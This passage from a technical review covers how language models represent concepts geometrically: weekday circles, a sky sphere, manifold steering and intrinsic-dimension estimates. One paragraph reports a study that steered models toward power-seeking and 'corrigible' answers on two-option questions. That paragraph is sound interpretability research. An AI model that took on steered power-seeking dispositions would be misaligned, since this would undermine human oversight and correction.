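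φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted it to half of each set and measured its predictions on the other half. For release dates, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself. After he rotated the top five functions to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades, with held-out R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. Averaging cannot have produced these results, because the probe works on single activations. The activation for an individual title therefore carries information about several functions of time, but most of the variation in each of these five cannot be read from it linearly.

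The probe is still subject to the general tendency towards waves. Its second function must be uncorrelated with its first, so if the first rises steadily with the year, the simplest smooth choice for the second is an arch. The probe also builds its functions from splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces, and penalises them for bending, so their smoothness is not a finding. The data can show how many of these functions predict new examples. On the map of the United States, 32 rotated functions picked out many individual states, which suggests that political boundaries contribute to what looks like a continuous geography.

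The theory behind the probe also assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept's value. This is doubtful for release dates, because musical styles change over the decades, so a curve fitted to the dates may partly reflect changes in genre. Testing the curve on held-out titles would not reveal the mistake, because they follow the same trends. Modell therefore also sought a different kind of evidence by using the curve to change the dates the model gave.

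### A map of the night sky

A sphere is harder to dismiss as an arch artefact. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report a spherical representation of the night sky in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the residual stream of seven open models with between 32 and 235 billion parameters. They then used linear regression on the top eight principal components to predict each object's position on a unit sphere, leaving that object out of the fit. In six of the seven models, the best layers reached an R² of 65–85%, with a median error of 12–21 degrees. A random guess would typically be 90 degrees off, and most constellations have a radius of 10–15 degrees.

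The researchers tested two alternatives to the sphere. The first was a flat star chart, which uses the celestial equivalents of latitude and longitude and has a seam where 360 degrees of longitude meets 0. When they modelled the distances between activations as a mixture of the chart's coordinates and the sphere's, the chart's longitude had no positive weight, while the sphere's coordinates still had strong weights. The second was a three-dimensional map, which would also include each star's distance from Earth, but they found no consistent relationship between that distance and how far out the model placed the star. They describe the sphere as the first known curved representation of more than one dimension that doesn't break down into simpler ones, although Tiblias and colleagues had already found that a sphere fitted cities best.

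These controls make a good case for a sphere over a flat map, but the original objection could still apply. The derivation for weekdays has a counterpart on the sphere. If objects are spread evenly over the sky and their similarity falls with the angle between them, the three leading components are the ordinary coordinates x, y and z. The prompts are also all questions about neighbours. Two stars close together share many neighbours, so a model about to name a neighbour should be in a similar state for both. That alone could produce the sphere, without the model storing or consulting a map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open whether co-occurrence in text explains their result.

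How clearly the sphere appears depends heavily on the prompts. The researchers began with a more varied set and kept the type that worked best. On general prompts, such as ones about an object's age or discovery, the sphere was almost undetectable in the top eight components and weak even in the top 32. The sphere is also much less accurate than the coordinates the models can give. When asked for these directly, the models that can reason step by step placed most objects to within one degree. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, did so for over 70% of the objects, yet it was the only model in which the researchers found hardly any sphere.

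## Does moving along a fitted curve change behaviour as predicted?

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a curve is to move the model's activations along that curve. Engels and colleagues tried this in 2024 with the circles that represent weekdays and months. They knew of no earlier work showing that a language model uses a circular representation of a concept.

### The weekday and month circles

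Engels et al. searched for features with more than one dimension by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They used two scores to test whether each feature was irreducible, meaning that it can't be split into parts that are independent or never active together. The first score is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates of the point cloud under any rotation, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a thin straight band, which is high if the feature is made of parts that are never active together. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Both scores describe only how the activations are distributed, so they can't show whether the model uses these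 features.

The team therefore gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right.

The researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a unit circle, so that each day landed near its ideal position. They then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to the ideal position of another day, and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer typically became about 13 times as probable as the old one. Because the rest of the activation was only an average,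 the result shows that a position on the circle is enough to specify the day, but not that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

They also tried positions that no day occupies, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2 from the centre. They concluded from the resulting map of answers that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

In ordinary text, Mistral's activations for days of the week form seven clusters, with nothing between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday" land between the clusters, shifted towards Monday and Wednesday respectively. Mistral can therefore produce activations between two days, but the researchers only plotted them and didn't test whether the model uses them.

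### Cutting across the circle

The midpoint between two points on a unit circle lies cos a from the centre, where a is half the angle between them. This distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days and 0.62 for days two apart, but only about 0.22 for Monday and Thursday, so the straight path between them passes close to the centre.

If a model's answer depends only on the angle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday should still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, but quickly. Each is the nearest day in angle for only 14% of the line, compared with a third of the arc. The component in the plane is also short on that stretch of the line, so anything else that affects the answer could easily outweigh it.

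### Manifold steering

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions with ordered answers, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the activation at layer 28, shortly before the model answers. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaged them across all prompts with the same correct answer, and drew a cubic spline exactly through the averages. The spline forms a closed loop for weekdays and months, and stays open for letters of the alphabet and for ages from 10 to 100.

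They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The researchers took the square root of every probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, so do the squares of these roots, and every output becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between two outputs p and q is then

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2,

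which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. The average outputs for the weekdays form a loop as well, because the model gives most of its spare probability to the days next to the right one.

The table gives the results of three tests on these curves. In each pair of numbers, the second is for a straight line.

| Task | Values | Prompts per value | Correlation with distances along the output curve | Total departure from natural outputs | R² of the path recovered from outputs |
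| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 7 | 7 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 12 | 7 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 24 | 2 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 91 | about 10 | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Distances along the activation curve match distances along the output curve much better than straight-line distances do. But the near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem. The distance between two ages along a curve is the sum of all the steps between them, and summing evens out differences between individual steps. Suppose every step on one curve had length 1, while the steps on the other varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 91 values, the two sets of distances would still have a correlation of about 0.99. Some agreement is also likely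 at layer 28 because few layers remain to rearrange the points.

To steer the model, the researchers moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps and recorded the output at each step. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, words unrelated to the question sometimes had more total probability than any single day.

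A flat circle doesn't predict these jumps if the rest of the network scores each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's own vector and picks the highest score. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, each day's score is the average of its values at the two ends. On a flat circle, Monday and Thursday each score (1 − 0.90)/2 = 0.05 at that point, while Tuesday and Wednesday each score (0.62 − 0.22)/2 = 0.20, so the days in between score highest. In the seven-day example from the discussion of PCA, the similarities were 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days zero, one, two and three apart. With those values, Monday and Thursday each score 0.56 at the halfway point and Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.375, so the answer jumps straight from Monday to Thursday. Such jumps are therefore a sign that the weekdays occupy more dimensions than the circle in the plot.

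To measure how unnatural an output p is, the team used

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where q is the nearest point on the output curve, and added this up over the 50 steps. The straight line's total was on average 2.8 times as large as the spline's. For weekdays, however, both totals are small. The sum Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 for identical outputs, was typically about 0.98 on the straight line and 0.99 on the spline. Presumably the straight path gives ordinary outputs for most of its length and strange ones only around the jump. For ages the gap was wider, at 0.76 against 0.90.

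The researchers replaced the whole activation when moving along the straight line, but only its 64 main components when moving along the spline, keeping the rest from the original prompt. This should make no difference for weekdays and letters, because the activations from those tasks' 49 and 48 prompts can vary in at most 48 dimensions, and the 64 components capture all of that variation. For ages, which had 909 prompts, replacing the whole activation also erased some information about the individual prompt, which could account for part of the straight line's larger total.

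### From behaviour back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 evenly spaced outputs along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for a path of activations that would make the model produce them. The search started from a straight line and used no information about the spline, but in all four tasks the resulting path was closer to the spline than the straight line was. This is better evidence than the steering results because the researchers did not choose the path in advance. The match was far from complete for ages, with an R² of 0.47. The R² also counts only the directions in which the spline itself extends, so a path that also moved in other directions would score just as highly.

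Weekdays and letters appear in order many times in training data, so the team also tested an arrangement that they had made up. They assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The model learns from this walk which words are neighbours.

The researchers fitted a two-dimensional sheet to the average activations for the 25 words. Distances along this sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along a similar sheet of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For 81 words arranged on a cylinder, the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. Moving along one coordinate of the grid's sheet shifted the output horizontally with almost no vertical change, and moving along the other did the opposite. This result is stronger than the one for the calendar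 because the model can't have taken the arrangement from its training text, although the researchers did supply the grid coordinates when they fitted the sheet.

The study also includes a network that predicts images of a car in a valley. Straight-line distances between its activations correlated at only 0.06 with distances along the output curve, because the activation curve folds back on itself and brings distant car positions close together. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.996. But the researchers had to calculate the probabilities for the car's position, which the network doesn't output, from the activation's distances to the average activations for different positions, so the agreement between the two curves is largely built in. The predicted images are more convincing evidence because the network's own decoder produced them.

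### Beliefs about a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with Wurgaft's, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 form a curved path.

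Linear classifiers identified which of nine means a list had with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a classifier trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the path, so no single direction represents a higher mean along the whole path.

The researchers then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight line, the model predicted numbers around 500, but their spread was much too wide. Along a spline, the spread stayed closer to 100. They show this in plots but give no summary measure of the effect. In a variant that used the classifiers' directions instead of the average activations, the spread held steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

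It is surprising that the straight line fails here. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation, computes a score for each number with a linear map, and converts the scores into probabilities. For an exact normal distribution, the score of the number n is −(n − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

−[(n − 300)² + (n − 700)²]/4σ² = −(n − 500)²/2σ² − 200²/2σ².

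The last term is the same for every n and doesn't affect the probabilities, so the result is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and an unchanged spread. The rescaling could only make the distribution narrower, so the extra width probably comes from numbers far from the mean, where the model's scores don't keep falling as steeply as the formula requires. Similarities that level off with distance also produced the jump from Monday to Thursday.

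A wide distribution can be natural for this model. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model's own path between the two beliefs therefore leaves the spread-100 curve, much as the straight line does. A test that treats every departure from a one-dimensional curve as unnatural would count this ordinary response to surprising evidence as a fault.

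Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar effect with weekdays. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B about intervals of up to 20 days, its answers were less certain for longer intervals, and its average activations formed a stack of rings, one for each range of intervals. Steering around a ring moved the outputs through the days in order, and the outputs were less certain on the rings for longer intervals. Certainty therefore seems to be a second coordinate that a single loop leaves out.

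Sarfati's team added the displacement for a change in mean to the displacement for a change in spread. The sum did not match the average activation for distributions with both changes, so the mean and the spread can't be separate terms in the additive mixture of manifolds. They could still be coordinates on one curved surface.

### Steering without a known order

The experiments so far used concepts whose order the researchers knew, and in the language tasks the model's answer was itself a value of the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has yet to be tested on concepts such as refusal or flattery, which are less directly linked to the output.

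In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried a curved method on concepts of this kind. They extended the activations with products of two or three coordinates, applied PCA in the enlarged space, moved in a straight line there, and converted the result approximately back to the original space. A straight line in the enlarged space corresponds to a curve in the original one. They measured how much this could raise the probability of a chosen answer to two-option questions, and compared it with adding a fixed vector.

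The curved method did better in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the fixed vector. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts human correction) by 93.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the fixed vector. But the fixed vector moved none of the four Phi results by more than 3 points, so it may have been a weak baseline.

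A second model scored the tone of free text out of 100, with mixed results. Averaged over humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, the curved method raised the scores by 28 points in Llama and 91 in Phi, while the fixed vector raised them by 49 and 80. The largest difference was for rudeness in Llama, which the fixed vector raised by 86 points and the curved method by 26.

Raval and colleagues attribute the successes to curvature, which they measured by training another network to compress the activations. They divided the shortest distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed codes, and took ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat space. But this ratio also depends on scale. If the activations were flat and the network only shrank them to a fifth of their size, every ratio would be 5.

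Their experiments on artificial spheres support the explanation better, because the curved method's advantage over straight steering grew as the researchers increased the curvature. Still, a larger effect on the answer shows only that the curved displacement was more effective. Power-seeking has no agreed intermediate values, so nobody can say what the output should have been halfway along the curve.

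### Would seven unrelated points pass the same tests?

A model could store the weekdays along seven perpendicular directions, with no circle and no notion of neighbouring days. A spline through these seven points in calendar order would still take the output from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, because the model names the right day at each point. A straight line from Monday to Thursday would skip the days between. Its outputs would also lie further from the output curve than the spline's, because that curve includes mixtures of Monday and Tuesday but none of Monday and Thursday. The reverse experiment would probably succeed too. All of this would hold even if the researcher scrambled the order of the days, as long as both curves used the same order.

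So the ordered transitions in Wurgaft and colleagues' steering experiments don't distinguish a circle from seven isolated points. The evidence that the real model has a calendar order comes from the distances between the averages and from the probability the model gives to neighbouring days. Two useful controls would be a spline through the same averages in the wrong order and a chain of straight lines through them in the right order. On a unit circle, such a chain is never more than 0.1 from the curve. If the chain steered the model as well as the correctly ordered spline did, the benefit would come from passing through the averages in the right order, and smoothness would add little. Leaving Wednesday out of the fit would test whether the model still answers "Wednesday" between Tuesday and Thursday.

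A gradual change in the output as activations move between two averages isn't evidence that the model represents a continuous variable. The network computes a continuous function of its activations, so its probabilities can't jump along any continuous path, although they can stay nearly constant and then change steeply. The gaps between averages are smaller for concepts with more values, but the interventions on Haiku's character counts also moved activations only between measured averages.

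Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting curves to naturally occurring activations helps rule out the arbitrary maps behind the non-linear representation dilemma. This is reasonable at the averages, where real activations determine the curve, but between the averages its shape depends on the choice of spline.

To show that a model uses the intermediate points, researchers would need questions whose answers depend on them. Six hours after "very early on Tuesday" it is still Tuesday, but six hours after "very late on Tuesday" it is Wednesday. If moving an activation a short way along the curve, without reaching the next day's cluster, changed the model's answer from Tuesday to Wednesday, that would show that the model uses the position between the days.

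## How many dimensions do activations occupy, and how smoothly?

The curves and surfaces discussed so far each represent one concept. A stronger claim is that all of a layer's activation vectors lie on one smooth low-dimensional set. Researchers test this by estimating how many dimensions the activations occupy and how quickly their variance falls across successive principal components.

### Counting components and counting coordinates

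Principal component analysis counts flat dimensions, which can far outnumber the intrinsic dimensions. For example, Haiku's representation of character counts spans six principal components but can be described by a single coordinate.

Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points instead. On a curve, doubling the search radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours found. On a surface it roughly quadruples the number, and on a d-dimensional set it multiplies it by about 2^d. A researcher can therefore estimate d from distances alone, without knowing what the activations represent.

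TwoNN, one of the most common estimators, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It assumes that the density of points is constant within each small neighbourhood. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball of radius r₂/x has (1/x)^d of that volume, so this is the probability that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x. It follows that the natural logarithm of μ is 1/d on average, and the estimate for n points is

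d ≈ n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ).

If four points have the ratios 1.2, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.4, the logarithms are about 0.18, 0.41, 0.10 and 0.34. These add up to 1.02, so the estimate is 4/1.02, or about 3.9. The standard error is roughly d/√n, which is about 2 here. The ratios get closer to 1 as the dimension increases, with a median of 2 on a curve and about 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

Two related estimators use more distant neighbours. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) averages over a point's k nearest neighbours, which makes it less variable. GRIDE compares the distances to two neighbours further out, such as the 64th and the 128th, so a researcher can see how the estimate changes with neighbourhood size.

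### What can mislead the estimators

The number of points needed for a good estimate rises steeply with the dimension. For a point at the centre of a ball of radius 1 that contains n evenly scattered points, the nearest neighbour is typically about n^(−1/d) away. With 10,000 points, this distance is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.63 in 20 and 0.91 in 100. In 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the edge of the ball, and the density is unlikely to be constant over such a distance. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and the MLE on manifolds of known dimension and found that both underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension rises.

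Noise has the opposite effect, because a curve with a little noise in every direction looks like a solid cloud at distances smaller than the noise. Using only some of the points increases the distances between neighbours and reduces this problem, but makes the estimate less precise.

Near-duplicates can distort the result too. If two activations are almost identical, so that r₁ is 0.001 and r₂ is 1, the logarithm of r₂/r₁ is 6.9. In 20 dimensions, the average logarithm is 0.05, so this one would count as much as 138 average ones. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) discards extremely large ratios for this reason.

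The formula also assumes that the data has the same dimension everywhere. If half the points lie on curves and half on 10-dimensional sets, the average logarithm is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and the estimate is 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8, although every point's neighbourhood has dimension 1 or 10.

### Estimates for language models

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) makes the clearest recent case for a single manifold. He proposes that each layer's activations lie on one smooth, connected manifold, although he accepts that the token embeddings may not. He estimated the manifold's dimension in six models, using about 1,800 activations per layer from Wikipedia text.

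| Model | Width of the residual stream | Highest TwoNN estimate | Highest MLE estimate | MLE estimate at the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

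In every model, the estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The TwoNN peaks are only 1–3% of the width and hardly change when the width more than doubles. But these are small models from 2019 to 2023, and the largest has only about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest. All six estimates also come from the same kind of text and the same number of activations, so part of their agreement could be due to the sample.

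Mabrok's evidence for smoothness is weaker. He fitted a flat subspace to each activation's nearest neighbours and found that only about 0.001% of their variance lay outside it. A flat subspace with as many dimensions as there are neighbours passes through all of them exactly, so a small remainder is evidence of smoothness only if the neighbours greatly outnumber the dimensions. The neighbourhoods are also large, because with 1,800 points in 20 dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is about 0.69 of the cloud's radius away, by the calculation above.

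The measured dimension also depends on which words are sampled. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in the open model Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 examples of each and GRIDE with the 64th and 128th neighbours. Nouns had the higher dimension at almost every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension, so the first result does not show that nouns have richer meanings.

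The reason is that activations for the same word tend to cluster together. The first comparison had about four examples of each noun, so a noun's 64th neighbour had to be a different noun. It had on average about 230 examples of each preposition, so even the 128th neighbour could be the same preposition in another sentence. The estimator was therefore measuring how nouns differ from one another in one case, and how a single preposition varies with its context in the other.

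Osman and colleagues predicted where the switch between these two measurements occurs. With N examples spread evenly over n words, each word has N/n examples, so the kth neighbour must be an example of a different word once k reaches N/n. The prediction held in all eight models they tested, for values of k from 16 to 512. The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, so it is not just a product of the choice of words. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only near the switch, and the researchers consider it an artefact.

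### Does the dimension really rise in the middle layers?

Some researchers take the middle peak as a sign that models form abstractions there, but Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer. One way to define a set's dimension is by how fast the number of balls needed to cover it grows as the balls shrink. Almost every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning it increases the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor L. If N balls of radius r cover a set, then N balls of radius Lr cover its image, so the number of balls needed grows no faster for the image than for the original set. For example, a layer made of such operations can't turn a curve into a surface, though it can fold or stretch it.

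Yet the estimates did rise in ResNet-34, a standard image network, even among images of a single category. GRIDE estimates from 10,000 prompts also rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimators don't track the true dimension, even allowing for a consistent error.

This argument is more convincing for image networks than for language models. The theorem covers the whole list of activations for a prompt, but researchers usually analyse only a language model's activation at the last token. Each layer computes that activation from the previous layer's activations at the last token and all earlier ones, so the last token's activations could gain dimensions as attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

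Schulte and Rügamer make a further argument that does apply to language models. There are only countably many finite texts, so a layer can produce only countably many activations. A countable set has dimension zero, so strictly every estimate above zero is wrong. This standard seems too strict to be useful, since Haiku's 150 average count vectors are also separate points, yet they line up along a curve at a slightly coarser scale. But the argument does mean that an estimate of 20 describes how activations are arranged at the distance between sampled neighbours, and that there is no exact value that more data would reveal.

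They also looked for the cause of the rise. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If two neighbours at distances 10 and 12 move to 20 and 22, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and a TwoNN estimate based on such ratios would rise from 5.5 to 10.5. Doubling both distances would have left the estimate unchanged. The width cannot be the cause, because it stays at 4,096 throughout these models, and the average angle between activations hardly changes.

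The estimates rose and fell much like a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect this spread. If so, an estimator intended to count curved coordinates in practice tracks something closer to the number of flat dimensions. The evidence so far is only that the two sets of curves closely resemble each other.

### A low estimate and many concepts

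Even an accurate intrinsic dimension estimate of 20 would be compatible with thousands of concepts in superposition. For example, 1,000 perpendicular lines that meet at the origin span 1,000 dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension is one because a point's position along its line takes only one coordinate. In general, a finite union of manifolds has the dimension of its largest member, however many members it has.

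The additive mixture of manifolds behaves similarly. If a model has 1,000 one-coordinate concepts and each token involves 20 of them, the activations fill an enormous number of 20-dimensional pieces. Intrinsic dimension measures how many coordinates can vary at once, so it doesn't limit the model's total number of concepts.

However, an estimator might not find the 20. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 concepts out of 1,000, so unless the same concepts usually occur together, no two of 10,000 sampled activations would lie on the same piece. The estimate would then depend on the distances between pieces, much as the estimate for 2,600 nouns depends on the distances between nouns.

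A low dimension estimate is weak evidence for a single smooth manifold, because a large collection of intersecting pieces could give the same estimate. Testing whether the dimension changes from place to place, as Robinson and colleagues did for token embeddings, is a more direct check.

### A spectral test of smoothness

Carsen Stringer and colleagues proposed a different test in 2019, when they were studying the visual cortex of mice. It uses the spectrum, which is the list of the principal components' variances from largest to smallest. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, summarise the theorem behind it. Suppose the inputs vary in d dimensions and a very large number of neurons respond to them. If the response is a differentiable function of the input, the variance of the nth component must fall off faster than

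n^−(1 + 2/d).

The spectrum's exponent has to exceed 3 for d = 1, 2 for d = 2 and 1.2 for d = 10. This threshold approaches 1 as the input gains more dimensions.

A model that Tatsukawa and Teramae (2024), in *Energy-information trade-off makes the cortical critical power law the optimal coding*, use for one-dimensional inputs shows where the exponent comes from. The input is an angle θ, and the responses are

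n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose a response depends on one angle θ and is made up of pairs of sine and cosine waves, where the nth pair has frequency n and variance proportional to n^(−α). As θ changes, the nth pair moves at a speed of n times its amplitude, so the squared speed of the whole response is proportional to the sum of the terms n^(2−α). This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3. With d input dimensions, the number of waves with frequencies up to f grows as f^d, so the nth component has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The terms become n^(2/d − α), and their sum is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d.

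The test can detect roughness that a plot of the first few components does not show. A differentiable curve needs an exponent above 3. The component variances of a long random walk fall off as 1/n², so the walk fails the test even though its first three components look smooth. Similarity that falls exponentially with distance, which Karkada and colleagues found for months and years, also gives an exponent of 2. This agrees with the earlier result that such a curve is continuous but has no definite direction.

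However, a spectrum that falls off quickly does not prove that a code is smooth. If the earlier temperature example had only the "cold" and "hot" clusters, one component would account for nearly all the variance, but the activation would jump between the clusters.

### From mice to language models

Stringer's team recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice as they viewed 2,800 photographs. From about the tenth principal component onwards, the variance fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1. Because photographs vary in many ways, this is close to the slowest decline that a differentiable code allows. The team suggested that the cortex encodes as much detail as it can without making its responses unstable.

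This led others to impose the same spectrum on artificial networks. Nassar and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and penalised departures from an exponent of 1. The penalty made their single-layer network harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the images. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues, 2022) tested many exponents and found that 2 to 3 often worked better, so the mouse's exponent is not the best in general, at least for small image networks.

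The exponents measured in language models are low. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) found that the exponent in GPT-2 XL was at most 1 at every layer. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the exponent rises with depth but falls during training, so training spreads the variance over more directions.

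With an exponent of 1 and 4,096 components, the first component has 11% of the variance and the first 410 have 74%. With an exponent of 2, the first component has about 61%. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) points out that layer width hardly matters above this exponent.

GPT-2 XL is also one of Mabrok's six models, with a TwoNN peak of about 20. If its activations formed a smooth 20-dimensional manifold, its spectrum would eventually have to fall off with an exponent above 1.1. Marshall and Kirchner's result appears to contradict this, but they analysed neurons, whereas Mabrok analysed the residual stream. They also fitted the exponent only to components 10 to 50, while the theorem concerns the far end of the spectrum, which may fall off differently.

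*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) shows that fitting only part of a spectrum can be misleading. It examines the spectrum of an information metric, which is a different matrix from the covariance of activations. A power law fits components 2 to 80 almost perfectly, but a single power law was the best description of the whole spectrum in fewer than 7% of cases.

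The spectrum may also reflect the data more than the network. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that when data passes through random weights and then a polynomial function, the output has the same exponent as the input, apart from a logarithmic correction. A slow fall-off could therefore come from the variety of the text rather than from a rough response to it. Language models also have discrete inputs. A token has no infinitesimally close neighbour, so the theorem applies only if we assume that a continuous quantity, such as a date or a temperature, underlies the text.

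### What a slow fall-off means in a finite network

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many neurons. Real networks have finitely many neurons and consist of continuous functions, so each layer's activations are a continuous function of the previous layer's, whatever the spectrum. In the example with an angle, the sum for the squared speed is finite for any α if it stops after 1,000 waves.

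The exponent still makes a large practical difference. With 1,000 waves, changing the angle by 0.001 radians moves the activation by about 0.1% of its length when α = 4 and about 25% when α = 1. Both codes are differentiable, but when α = 1 a straight-line approximation fails after a tiny step. A slow fall-off in a real network is therefore evidence of fine structure at the scale of the measurement, but doesn't show that the network is discontinuous.

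Fine structure doesn't necessarily make a concept harder to read. Tatsukawa and Teramae calculated how accurately an ideal decoder could recover the input from noisy responses. The accuracy did not fall below the critical exponent, where the infinite code is no longer differentiable. The rapid waves get larger there, but a decoder can still use the slow ones. A probe could likewise recover a date or a count accurately from a few slow components, even if the full activation moved too erratically for a smooth curve with a few coordinates to follow.

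## Which representations are not smooth manifolds?

A set whose dimension changes from place to place is not a manifold, even if a smooth curve or surface fits parts of it well. Robinson and colleagues looked for such changes among token embeddings. Other researchers have found fractal sets inside transformers and, in small image networks, disorder that a smooth description would not reveal.

### Counting neighbours around a token

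Robinson and colleagues took one token at a time and counted how many others lie within a distance r of it. If the embeddings form a d-dimensional manifold and r is small, this number N(r) grows in proportion to r^d, so

log N(r) ≈ d log r + constant.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope d. The slope around the token "#" in GPT-2 is about 53, so a ball with a 10% larger radius contains about 150 times as many tokens.

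A stratified space consists of smooth pieces (strata), often of different dimensions, joined together. A sheet of paper with a hair glued to its edge is an example. A small ball around a point on the hair contains only hair, so the slope of log count against log radius is 1. Once the ball is large enough to reach the paper, the number of points inside it rises much faster.

A fall in the slope can have a more ordinary cause. On a long, narrow ribbon, the slope is 2 until the ball reaches the ribbon's edges, then drops to about 1. Noise could produce a similar drop by slightly thickening a curve. Robinson and colleagues allow for this with a broader hypothesis, the fibre bundle, in which a copy of the same small space (here, the width of the ribbon) sits over every point of a larger one. They proved that on a smooth fibre bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows, as long as the radius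 stays below the set's reach. Any significant change of slope therefore counts against a manifold without edges, but only a rise also counts against a fibre bundle.

The test covered every token in four open models and rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the change of slope had a p-value below 0.001. The "expected by chance" columns assume that the published p-values are uncorrected.

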